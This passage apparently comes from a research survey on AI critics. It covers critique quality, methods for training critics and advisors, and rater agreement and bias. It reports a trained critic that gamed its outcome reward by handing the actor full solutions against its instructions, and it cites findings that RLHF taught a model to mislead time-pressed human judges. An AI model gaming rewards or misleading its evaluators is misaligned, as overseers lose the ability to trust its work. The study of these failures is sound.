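| Llama2-70B | InternLM2-20B | 6.85 | 6.32 | 12.5% |
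| Llama2-70B | Human-edited | 8 | 7.11 | 42.3% |

For both actors, better-rated feedback led to better revisions. But the jump to 50.5% and 42.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the human-edited feedback on mathematics and code began as a draft by GPT-4, which had access to the correct answers. If the feedback contained the answer or something close to it, the actor had much less to work out.

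Lan and colleagues also asked models to revise without any feedback. These are averages over the models they tested:

| Feedback | Revision rating, language tasks | Correct revisions, maths and code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 14.4% |
| The actor's own | 5.48 | 13.0% |
| Human-edited | 7.12 | 43.7% |

The revision gain from the actors' own feedback was small but positive on language tasks and slightly negative on mathematics and code. Comparing the revisions with the original answers, many of which were wrong, would have counted every correct revision as a success for the feedback.

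Human annotators also sorted the faults in the models' feedback. The most common were overlooked errors and poor or missing suggestions for revision. Feedback could therefore fail because it wasn't constructive, even when it was entirely true.

Kim and colleagues later found a case in which higher-rated critiques did little to improve revisions. They kept the answer and the actor the same and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. A judge that saw only the critiques consistently preferred the larger critic's. On average, though, the actor followed them no more closely, and in some cases less closely, and its revisions improved little.

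These findings are compatible. Lan and colleagues compared feedback that varied widely in quality, some of it written with access to the correct answers. When all the critiques are reasonably good, the actor's ability to apply them may matter more than the differences a rater notices.

### Helping a person choose the correct program

A critique can also help a person judge the work. Saunders and colleagues tested this with summaries that contained a deliberately hidden flaw. People found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with a model's critiques. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so they weren't simply accepting everything the model wrote.

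McAleese and colleagues tried a harder version with competition programming problems. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and formed pairs in which one program passed all its tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct and couldn't run the code. Some of them saw one critique of each program.

The critiques made no significant difference, even though accuracy fell sharply on harder problems, which left plenty of room for help. Raters in the main study had preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, but preferring a critique doesn't show that it will help its reader make a better decision.

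McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had sampled many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but sampled each critique only once, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in these programs. They also used an early critic without the search method that made the final version more thorough, so the result doesn't rule out that a better critic would help.

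The main study had to assume that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and then to a better chatbot. The experiment tests part of this assumption, but McAleese and colleagues never trained a chatbot on assisted ratings to check the rest. They mention that the assumption could fail even if people catch more bugs, because a critic may introduce a consistent bias of its own, which the chatbot would learn.

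### Damaging critiques before training

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures learning gain directly and tests which qualities of a critique affect it. A model drafts a detailed description of a video, a trained annotator critiques the draft, and the model uses the critique to correct it. The annotator revises the critique until the description is accurate.

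The critiques are of unusually high quality. The annotators had experience in fields such as filmmaking, and only the top 3% of more than 600 applicants were hired after six exams. A second person checked every critique and every corrected description. Annotators earned a bonus for error-free work, and reviewers earned one for valid corrections.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can watch videos, on about 15,000 examples. It learned to write descriptions, to tell corrected descriptions from drafts, and to write critiques. They then repeated the training after Gemini 2.5 Pro had damaged the critiques in one of three ways. Suppose a draft says that a man is wearing white, and the critique says "the man is wearing black, not white":

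- To make the critique inaccurate, Gemini changed "black" to "blue". If the draft had no errors, it invented one.
- To make the critique incomplete, Gemini removed a necessary correction.
- To make the critique unconstructive, Gemini removed the solution, leaving "the man is not wearing white".

The description and critique scores measure how many short word sequences each text shares with a human-approved reference. The middle column shows how often the model recognised the better of two descriptions, where guessing gives 50%.

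| Critiques used in training | Descriptions | Recognising the better one | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, without second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| Written by Gemini without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

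All three kinds of damage reduced the learning gain considerably. Inaccuracy did the most harm on every measure, followed by incompleteness and then lack of constructiveness. When the model trained only on corrected descriptions, without critiques or labels for the better description, its own descriptions scored 12.0. Training with inaccurate critiques therefore made the model no better at describing videos than training without critiques.

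A plausible reason is that an inaccurate critique still gives a clear instruction. If an object is neither blue nor white, a model that follows "blue, not white" replaces one mistake with another, while "not white" doesn't introduce a new false fact. In this workflow the critique also determines the corrected description, so an inaccurate critique can harm the model both directly and through that description.

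CriticGPT's raters seemed more willing to tolerate fake problems, which a person can ignore after checking. A model in training can't do this, so developers probably need to weight accuracy more heavily when they collect critiques for training than when they collect them for human readers.

We should be careful with the exact order of the three qualities. The researchers didn't match the amount of damage across the qualities, and replacing a fact may be a bigger change than deleting a suggestion. The qualities also overlap, because removing "black" takes away both the solution and a piece of information. The score for critiques is partly circular, since a model trained on damaged critiques will write critiques that differ from good ones.

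This experiment hardly tests causal quality. When a description says "white" and the man is wearing black, a critic only has to find the false word to diagnose the error. Measuring how much training suffers when critiques blame the wrong step would require a similar experiment with failed agent runs, where the visible error may result from an earlier mistake.

Cen and colleagues criticise earlier collections of critiques, including the one by Saunders and colleagues, for often naming errors without correcting them. Their results support this criticism, although missing corrections did less harm than false corrections.

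### Three rewards for a critic

Developers who train a critic by reinforcement learning have to decide what to reward. Kim and colleagues compared three options. In each, GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, and Qwen3-8B was both the actor and the starting point for the critic:

- Text quality: the judge reads the critique and rates whether it is valid, specific, important and actionable. It ignores the revision.
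- Improvement: the judge compares the revision with the first draft. It ignores the critique.
- Both together: the judge reads the draft, critique and revision, and gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique targets a real weakness, the actor follows it and the targeted aspect improves.

A critic can earn a high reward for the quality of its critique by giving excellent advice that the actor can't carry out. It can also earn a high reward for improvement with irrelevant advice, if the actor ignores it and improves the text anyway. For example, if a critique asks for a livelier opening and the actor repairs the ending instead, the improvement reward goes up, but the combined reward should stay low.

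The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, the actor revised the draft with each one, and training made the critic more likely to write the better-scoring critiques. The researchers then used the trained critic to train the actor. They took pairs in which the revision was better than the first draft, and trained the actor to favour the revision when it writes without help. The table gives the revision gain before the actor's training and the actor's unaided score afterwards, both on WritingBench. The actor's unaided score before training was 72.33.

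| Critic | Revision gain | Actor's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, only prompted | 0.52 | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for text quality | 0.93 | 75.18 |
| Rewarded for improvement | 1.14 | 75.63 |
| Rewarded for both together | 1.81 | 75.96 |

The combined reward was best on both measures and led on two other benchmarks. But the differences after training were small. Its lead over the improvement reward was 0.33 points, and scores varied by about 0.1 when the same trained model answered again. That variation doesn't include differences between training runs, and each reward seems to have had only one run. On another benchmark's long creative texts, the lead was larger (53.8 against 45.1), and the reward for text quality beat the reward for improvement.

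The first two rows rank differently in the two columns. Critiques from GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest revision gain, yet the actor trained with them did slightly better than the one trained with the text-quality critic. This gap is too small to support a strong conclusion, but there is reason to expect differences between critics to shrink in training, because the researchers kept only successful revisions, and the same number for each critic. A critic that often gives bad advice can therefore still supply enough good examples.

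The main comparison also doesn't include an actor trained on revisions made without a critique. The revision results are convincing because they have a no-critique control. Qwen3-8B improved its drafts by almost a point when revising alone, so some of the improvement after training would probably have happened without a critic.

Three students compared the actors' answers to 50 writing prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with the combined reward to the untrained actor on 42 prompts, rated the two as tied on 5, and preferred the untrained actor on 3. They also preferred the combined-reward actor to the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B's critiques on 35 prompts, and preferred the latter on 7. They did not compare the combined-reward actor with actors trained using either of the other two rewards.

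Kim and colleagues also trained critics for two other actors and used those critics to train Qwen3-8B. The critic made for Llama-3.2-3B raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.29 points and the one made for Qwen3-4B raised it by 2.75, compared with 3.63 for the critic made for Qwen3-8B. Both critics made for other actors did worse than the larger model without critic training, which raised the score by 3.08.

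The best critic for an actor may also change as the actor learns. When the researchers alternated between training the critic and the actor for three rounds, with the same total amount of data, the score rose further to 76.72.

### Advisors trained on task outcomes

When a task has a clear success or failure, developers can train a critic without a judge. Caddie, the method in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, stops an agent at a random step and has the critic write 16 critiques of the agent's progress. The agent continues once with each critique, and the critic receives a reward if the agent succeeds. Caddie trains only the critic.

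The researchers trained critics for questions that require combining facts from several texts and for household tasks in a text game. Both critic and agent were versions of Qwen3-4B. These are the agent's success rates:

| Critic | Questions, 20 passages supplied | Questions, Wikipedia search | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, only prompted | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
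| Kimi K3, only prompted | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The trained critic more than doubled the agent's success rate in all three settings, and in two of them it was far more useful than Kimi K3, a much larger model. It also raised Kimi K3's own success rate on the questions with supplied passages from 38.6% to 51.0%. When Kimi K3 received advice from another copy of itself, its success rate fell to 30.2%.

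The critic helps the agent during a task but produces no lasting learning, because the agent returns to its old success rate once the critic is removed. Training the agent directly on the questions with supplied passages raised its unaided success rate to 49.7%, slightly higher than it had reached with the critic. A new critic trained for this stronger agent raised the rate to 63.6%. The old critic, trained for the weaker agent, raised it to only 51.7%, which again suggests that critics need to be retrained as their agents improve.

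The most useful advice differed between agents. In a web search test, the 4B agent tended to stop too early and did best when the critic suggested another search. A 27B agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and did best when the critic told it to finish. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so this was not a controlled comparison.

The timing of a critique also mattered. In one setting, the 4B agent succeeded 17.8% of the time when it received a critique at step 3 and 30.9% of the time at step 4. A rater who sees only a critique's text can't predict this difference.

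The researchers considered including the no-critique control in the reward. Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time without a critique, 50% with one critique and 30% with another. Both critiques are harmful, but if training compares them only with their average of 40%, the first gets a reward of +10 points. Compared with the control, they would get −10 and −30.

In practice, subtracting a control score from every critique's score made no clear difference to training. The version with the control improved faster at first and later fell behind, but the researchers ran it only once and evaluated it on only 20 tasks. In theory, too, subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which critique scores highest. A control is essential for finding out whether a critic helps, but training can still find the better critiques without one.

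### When the critic hands over the answer

A more serious problem with rewarding outcomes is that a critic can succeed by doing the actor's work. The researchers saw this when they tried their method on mathematics. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out full solutions for the actor to copy.

Rewarding the critic for the agent's success rate encourages it to give away the solution. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of an attempt at a maths problem. Three give sound advice, after which the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The fourth contains a complete and correct solution, which the agent always copies. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.7. The complete solution is 0.3 above this average and each piece of sound advice is 0.1 below it, so training makes the solution more likely and the advice less likely.

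If the agent copies every solution the critic gives, the reward measures only how often the critic solves the problem. Such a critic produces a large revision gain, and comparison with a control without a critique doesn't reveal the copying, because the agent does better when it has the answer.

Tasks that require searches make it harder for the critic to give the agent the answer, because the critic may not have the information it needs, but they don't prevent it. In one web search task, the agent had to find the title of a scientific paper. The trained critic supplied the title and told the agent to return the final answer, although it had been instructed during training not to answer the question.

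The advice was still useful in the ordinary sense. The agent had already found the title, so the important part was telling it to stop searching. When it received advice from an untrained critic instead, it kept searching and never submitted a valid answer. But the advice also included the answer, so we can't tell from the success alone whether the agent succeeded because it was told to stop or because it was given the answer.

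The large gains in the table are open to the same doubt. A 4B agent trained directly on the questions with supplied passages solved 49.7% of them alone, so a trained 4B critic might be working out many of the answers itself. But the trained agent solved 63.6% with its critic, and the critic trained with Wikipedia searches also helped somewhat with customer-service tasks that were not in its training. The critics are therefore unlikely to be only passing on answers.

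A more direct test would be to remove the answer from each critique and run the agent again. If most of the gain remained, the critic would be giving guidance beyond the answer itself.

### Moving reward to the events that explain it

A training algorithm can also use an explanation to identify which of an actor's own actions deserve the reward. Reinforcement learning usually gives more credit to actions shortly before a reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an action 500 steps earlier gets less than 1% of the credit ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$), even if the reward depended entirely on it.

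Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, instead have a language model name the earlier events that explain an outcome, and move the reward to those events. They call this an Explanatory World Model. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the whole run and gives each event it names a weight between 0 and 1. The program drops events below a minimum weight. If event $c$ has weight $w_c$, its share of the reward is

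$$\bar{w}_c = \frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}},$$

where the sum covers all the remaining events.

Suppose an agent in a survival game ends with a reward of 4. The model attributes this reward to three earlier events: collecting stone (weight 0.9), making a wooden sword (0.3) and drinking water (0.05). If the minimum weight is 0.1, drinking water is excluded. Collecting stone then gets 0.9/1.2 of the reward, which is 3, and making the sword gets 1.

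The program can then repeat the step. If the model attributes collecting stone to making a wooden pickaxe earlier, making the pickaxe gets all 3 points. If it attributes the sword equally to collecting wood and placing a table, each gets half of the sword's 1 point. The total is still 4, but the points now go to much earlier actions.

The rule uses only relative weights. If the model names a single event and gives it a weight of 0.2, that event gets the full reward, even though the model rated the connection as weak. An event in the middle of a chain can also lose all its reward. After the second step, collecting stone and making the sword have no reward left because the program has passed it all on.

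Corcoll and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a survival game of this kind. They added up the rewards for technological achievements and gave the agent the total only at the end of each episode. A standard learning algorithm scored barely better than random actions. LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to assign credit, made some progress. The explanations led to higher scores than LaRe at every episode length, slightly higher at 150 steps and about twice as high at 1,000.

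In this experiment the program moved the reward only once. The most natural explanation of a final reward for several achievements is the achievements themselves, so the model mostly had to put the rewards back where the game normally gives them. Doing so is useful when the original rewards are unavailable, but it doesn't require much insight into why the agent succeeded.

A second game, WordCraft, is a better test of causal quality. The agent combines items to create new ones, and gets a reward only when it creates the target. When the target took three combinations, only the explanation method solved the task, and it did almost as well as a version that received the true recipes, so the model's explanations must have been largely correct, or at least correct enough for training.

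The researchers also tried six kinds of explanation, but on data from a video app and not in either game. Each prompt asked the model which videos had contributed to a user's later return:

| Kind of explanation | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Plausible contributors |
| Counterfactual | Events without which the outcome would be less expected |
| Hard to vary | An explanation that depends on the details of this user's history |
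| Broad | Stable preferences that also explain more than this outcome |
| Simple | As few underlying preferences as possible |
| Integrated | A combination of breadth, simplicity and specific evidence |

The weights determined how much each video counted when a small language model learned to predict which videos users would like. With all six kinds, the model distinguished liked videos from skipped ones better than with equal weights. Broad explanations did best, with a gain of about 2 percentage points. But they hardly helped to rank the right video near the top of a list, where LaRe showed the largest differences from equal weights.

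No method is clearly best, especially given only three training runs for each. The counterfactual prompt comes closest to the but-for test of causation, but it wasn't the best at predicting likes. Broad explanations may do better in this task because a user's general tastes predict future likes better than the exact cause of one visit. The ranking could well be different for an agent that has to fix a particular mistake.

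The method also depends on the language model's prior knowledge. In a test with film recommendations, it worked less well when the researchers hid the films' names. It did worse than ordinary training on immediate rewards when the videos in the app had anonymous labels. A model trained on text about survival games can guess that players get a pickaxe before stone, but it has much less information to use when the log identifies items only by number.

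## How far raters agree and what sways them

In most of these studies, only one person rated each critique. Someone else might have rated it differently, so a critic's score depends partly on who rated its critiques. To find out how much, researchers have two or more people label some of the same critiques independently, then measure how closely their labels match, which is called inter-annotator agreement. Different ways of measuring it can give very different answers.

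### Percentage agreement

In the study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim and colleagues had two scientists independently rate each of 908 criticisms. For 85.8% of them, the two scientists agreed on whether the criticism was correct.

We can work out the counts behind this percentage, because a criticism got two significance ratings only if both scientists had called it correct:

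| Criticisms by | Both accepted | Both rejected | Disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 470 | 11 | 87 | 568 |
| AI reviewers | 273 | 25 | 42 | 340 |
| All | 743 | 36 | 129 | 908 |

The scientists agreed mainly about which criticisms to accept. When one rejected a criticism, the other rejected it only 36% of the time.

How the AI reviewers compare with the human ones depends on how we count criticisms that the two scientists disagreed about. If a criticism is incorrect only when both scientists rejected it, the AI reviewers' error rate is 7%, 3.5 times the humans' 2%. If one rejection is enough, the rates are 20% for the AI reviewers and 17% for the humans.

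The scientists also agreed more about the AI reviewers' errors. When one scientist rejected an AI criticism, the other also rejected it 54% of the time, compared with 20% for human criticisms. The AI reviewers had to state each claim separately and quote evidence for it, which may have made their mistakes easier to recognise. But the scientists knew which criticisms came from AI, so a shared distrust of AI could also explain the agreement.

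### Correcting for chance

Two people who tick "correct" most of the time will often agree even if they haven't read the criticisms. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we expect by chance if each rater used the labels at their usual rates but ignored the items. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

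Across both ratings, the scientists called 88.9% of the criticisms correct. By chance, both would say "correct" with probability $0.889^2$ and "incorrect" with probability $0.111^2$, so

$$p_e = 0.889^2 + 0.111^2 \approx 0.80, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.858 - 0.803}{1 - 0.803} \approx 0.28.$$

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance. It assumes that raters guess only on some of the items, and that there are few such items when nearly everything gets the same label. If $\pi$ is the average share of items that the raters call correct, then for two labels

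$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi) = 2 \times 0.889 \times 0.111 \approx 0.20, \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.858 - 0.197}{1 - 0.197} \approx 0.82.$$

Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82 for the same ratings. They prefer AC1 because kappa can be low when one label is much more common than the other, even if raters rarely disagree. On a widely used verbal scale, the kappa counts as "fair" agreement and the AC1 as "almost perfect".

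Two imaginary cases help to show what the coefficients reward:

| Case | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters call half of the criticisms correct | 85.8% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The actual study, with 88.9% called correct | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Raters tick "correct" at random 88.9% of the time | 80.3% | 0 | 0.75 |

Raters who never read the criticisms could get an AC1 of 0.75, so the study's 0.82 is weak evidence that the scientists can tell which criticisms are false. But the scientists did read them, and if two experts independently find that about nine in ten are sound, they agree about something important that kappa does not count. Kappa is more informative about whether raters find the same errors, while AC1 is more lenient and suits cases where we only want to know how often they give the same answer.

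Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if someone shuffled the labels among the items. For the scientists' correctness ratings, $D_o$ is 0.142 and $D_e$ is about 0.197, so alpha is 0.28, the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it also works with more than two raters and when some ratings are missing.

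On an ordered scale, such as 0 to 3, two raters who give a critique 2 and 3 disagree less than two who give it 0 and 3. Weighted kappa accounts for this by penalizing larger differences more, and alpha can do the same.

### Agreement in different studies

Researchers have applied these coefficients to several kinds of judgement. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked three people to find critical failures in instructions that language models had written for everyday tasks. A critical failure is a mistake or omission that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. For example, one model's instructions for selling a share of an apartment left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to decide whether to buy it. The three people were rating instructions, not critiques, but like critics they had to find what goes wrong and where.

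In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) built a critic for surveys and experiments. It runs a draft survey on simulated participants and uses their reasoning to find questions that people could misunderstand. Four of the researchers rated its critiques from 0 (wrong, a matter of personal opinion or out of scope) to 3 (ignoring it could seriously compromise the results). They rated errors in the survey separately from "missed opportunities", which are useful things the survey doesn't ask about.

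| Study | What the raters judged | Raters and items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Whether a critique caught the known bug, had nitpicks, had fake problems or was complete | Contractors, code with inserted bugs | Alpha highest for the known bug, lower for the rest |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Whether a critique had the right place and reason (three labels) | 3 raters, 15 runs | Alpha 0.78 |
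| Chen and colleagues | Which agent caused a failure | 3 raters, 220 runs | Alpha 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which step caused it | 3 raters, 220 runs | Alpha 0.64 |
| Chang and colleagues | Whether instructions contain a critical failure | 3 raters, 200 sets of instructions | Alpha 0.593 |
| Chang and colleagues | Where the first critical failure is | 3 raters, 200 sets of instructions | Alpha 0.307 |
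| Hazra and colleagues | Quality of critiques of survey errors | 4 raters, last two practice rounds | Weighted kappa 0.48, then 0.77 |
| Hazra and colleagues | Quality of suggested additions | 4 raters, last two practice rounds | Weighted kappa 0.71, then 0.85 |
| Kim and colleagues | Correctness of a criticism | 2 raters each, 908 criticisms | Kappa 0.28, AC1 0.82 |
| Kim and colleagues | Significance (three levels) | 2 raters each, 743 criticisms | Kappa 0.31, AC1 0.44 |
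| Kim and colleagues | Sufficiency of evidence | 2 raters each, 583 criticisms | Kappa 0.12, AC1 0.86 |

We can't rank the studies by these numbers. The alpha of 0.78 for Counsel, the dataset by Pisupati and colleagues, looks far better than the scientists' kappa of 0.28. But Counsel's raters used their three labels much more evenly, for about 49%, 26% and 25% of critiques. With that mix, shuffled labels would disagree 63% of the time, so an alpha of 0.78 means that the raters disagreed about 14% of the time. In other words, they agreed on about 86% of labels, almost exactly as often as the scientists did. (This assumes that the 15 runs that all three raters labelled had the same mix as the whole dataset.)

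The samples also differ. Counsel has about five labelled critiques per run, so its coefficient was probably calculated from fewer than a hundred critiques. Chen and colleagues divided their 220 failed runs evenly among three people, and it's unclear how many runs got more than one independent label.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, and in all three studies people agreed more on the broad judgement than on the finer one. Chang's three raters agreed much better about whether there was a critical failure than about where the first one was. Chen's raters agreed better about the agent than about the step. The scientists gave the same answer less often on significance (59.9%) than on correctness (85.8%), though they chose from three levels of significance and only two of correctness.

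### What raises agreement and what it costs

Raters agree more when they know which fault a critique should mention. CriticGPT's contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed considerably more on code with an inserted bug, where they could read a description of the bug, than on ordinary low-rated code, where they had no such description.

Disagreement between raters also seems to affect training. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed too often for the reward model to learn a clear preference. But many unmodified answers contain no serious bug, so these comparisons may have taught the critic less even where raters agreed.

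A drawback is that the known fault may not be typical. Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and natural bugs with good descriptions are ones somebody has already noticed, which excludes those that everyone overlooks.

A known fault can also make raters or scoring programs ignore everything else. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert errors that invalidate important claims in machine learning papers. This gives 713 cases in which the fault is known. But if a critic instead finds a serious mistake that was already in the paper, the benchmark counts it as a failure. The researchers used only papers that had passed peer review, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

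Raters can also disagree about how to weigh a critique's claims against each other. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that makes only two minor complaints. Two raters could agree about every claim in both critiques and still choose differently, because one of them minds false claims more. Rating each claim separately avoids this disagreement, but someone has to split up the critiques first, and a developer can't tell from the separate ratings which critique to prefer.

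Overall scores also depend on how strict a rater is. If one person rates three critiques 3, 4 and 5 and another rates them 5, 6 and 7, they agree on the order but never give the same critique the same score. Asking raters to rank critiques removes this problem, but they can still disagree about how much different faults matter. CriticGPT's contractors disagreed often even though they were ranking critiques.

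Reducing the number of possible answers can also raise agreement, but it may hide disagreement about causes. Chang and colleagues got their alphas of 0.593 and 0.307 from the same people and the same instructions. If one rater objects to the missing 30-day wait in the apartment example and another objects to an earlier step, they agree that the instructions fail but disagree about why. A yes-or-no question is enough for deciding whether the instructions work, which is what Chang and colleagues wanted, but it would be a poor way to rate the causal quality of a critique.

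Raters probably also agree more when they can see how a run ended. Counsel's raters could read the steps after the one they were judging, which often show whether an action caused trouble. The study had no group of raters who couldn't see the later steps, so we don't know how much this contributed to the high alpha.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was, can sway several raters in the same way. For example, an agent might choose between two equally credible web pages and happen to pick the outdated one. Three raters who have seen the resulting failure might all call the choice an error, although the agent had no way of knowing. A critic that flagged the choice on a vague suspicion could then get three "spot on" labels.

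Practice improves agreement, sometimes a lot. In Chang's early trials, alpha was only 0.273. Many raters either treated every difference from the reference instructions as critical or overlooked obvious failures in fluent text. After the researchers improved the training material, added examples, tested the applicants and kept the three who best understood the task, alpha rose to 0.593. Because the training material and the raters both changed, we can't tell which mattered more.

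Hazra and colleagues used the same four raters throughout. The raters drafted their rating guide together, then rated critiques independently in three rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the guide after each round. From the second round to the third, agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.48 to 0.77 for survey errors and from 0.71 to 0.85 for missed opportunities.

Agreement after so much practice shows that people can learn to apply a set of rules consistently, but not that others would share the judgement behind those rules. The agreement may also fade once the practice ends. Hazra's raters then divided the remaining critiques with no overlap, so nobody could check whether they still agreed. Counsel's raters did the same after the first 15 runs, although a senior annotator reviewed some of their work.

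Checking many claims requires expertise, but experts can still disagree. Kim and colleagues sent each scientist a list of ten papers and asked which they felt qualified to judge. The scientists then worked from written guidelines without a practice session. A "slight doubt" was enough to reject a criticism, and experts can reasonably differ about what counts as one. Practice on shared examples might have raised their agreement more than even closer expertise in the papers' subjects. Specialists are hard to find, which is presumably why only 27 of the 82 papers got a second rating.

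### Length, self-interest and claims that raters can't check

Disagreement between raters is partly random, and averaging over more raters reduces it. A bias that most raters share doesn't average out.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested one such bias in an experiment at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. They lengthened ten human-written reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for instance by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and senior reviewers to rate either the original or the longer version of one review.

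The longer versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. If we pick one rater of each version of the same review at random, the longer version wins about 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Raters also scored four separate qualities on a five-point scale:

| Quality | Advantage of the longer version |
|---|---|
| Covers everything required | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
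| Supports its claims | 0.31 |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

Raters still favoured longer reviews when they judged each criterion separately. The bias was largest for coverage, where raters thought the longer reviews covered more problems even though they didn't. This is worrying for studies that ask people whether a critique is complete.

People seem to give credit for length even when it adds nothing new, although the padding here was extreme and ten reviews is a small number. Length can still matter, because critiques with more claims tend to catch more bugs. Researchers who compare a wordy critic with a concise one should therefore check whether the extra text contains extra claims.

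Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance. This part of the study was not an experiment, so the rejections might have been worse reviews. But the bias remained when the researchers compared the authors' ratings with those of people who had no stake in the paper and controlled for length. Authors know their work best and can easily spot a misreading, but they are poor judges of whether an unwelcome criticism is fair.

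People favour their own critiques too. While collecting training data for CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors rank their own description of a bug they had inserted alongside three model critiques. The contractors typically rated their own work higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique. Nobody rated their own critiques in the final evaluation, but the training data included these inflated ratings. Because the human descriptions were on average less than half as long as the models' critiques, the ratings could have trained the reward model to give short critiques higher scores.

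Other mistakes happen because raters can't check a claim. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, the code encrypts a message using the Python library `pycryptodome`, and CriticGPT makes two objections:

- The code imports the library under the name `Crypto`, but should use the library's preferred name, `Cryptodome`, to avoid a clash with an outdated library.
- The code throws away the authentication tag, so the recipient can't detect whether someone has changed the message.

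McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of CriticGPT's comments here is a fake problem, but they don't say which. The objection about the tag is correct. The objection about the name is at least partly wrong, because `pycryptodome` normally uses the name `Crypto`, while `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate version of the library. The risk of a clash with the outdated library is real, though. A programmer who doesn't know these libraries would find the two objections equally plausible. The rating form lets contractors answer "I'm unsure", but this helps only when they realize they are unsure.

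### Confident and persuasive wording

When raters can't check a claim, they may rely on how it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer in more and less assertive tones. Judged against the researchers' own checks, paid annotators were more likely to miss factual errors in the assertive answers. A critic that writes "This will corrupt the data" might therefore get higher ratings for correctness than one that writes "This might corrupt the data", even if the cautious version is more accurate.

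Fluent text can also hide mistakes that take no special knowledge to spot. Chang and colleagues give the example of instructions to cut a board into five equal pieces and later put the largest piece on top. Each step sounds sensible by itself, so a rater notices the contradiction only by comparing the two.

Training a model on human approval can make its mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge answers to reading and programming tasks under time pressure. Ordinary training with human feedback, with no instruction to mislead, made the model better at convincing these people but not at solving the tasks, and they accepted wrong answers more often than before.

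Both studies concern answers rather than critiques, but a rater deciding whether to believe a critique faces the same problem. Raters will probably find it harder to resist good arguments for false claims as models improve. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was already more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

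### Agreement on the wrong answer

None of the agreement coefficients uses the true answer. Suppose that, of 100 critiques, 80 are true and 20 describe a fake problem, 18 of them convincingly. Two raters each accept the 80 true critiques and the 18 convincing false ones, and reject the other two. They agree on every critique, so kappa, AC1 and alpha are all 1, although both raters missed 90% of the fake problems.

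A shared bias can raise agreement. If two raters can't judge the content of a set of critiques but both give higher scores to longer ones, their scores will match far more often than chance would predict. If a researcher cuts all the critiques to the same length, agreement will fall, even though the ratings have become no less accurate. Adding raters wouldn't remove the bias. With a hundred raters like those in Goldberg's experiment, the average score would be very precise, but the padded reviews would still be rated about half a point too high.

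Shared interests can have a similar effect. The four people who rated the critiques in Hazra's study had helped develop the system that produced many of them. They gave its critiques of survey errors an average of 2.44 out of 3, compared with 2.31 for a language model that hadn't simulated any participants and 1.53 for people who had taken the survey. A high kappa among the system's developers doesn't rule out a slight shared preference for the kind of critique it writes, though its critiques may well be better than the human ones.

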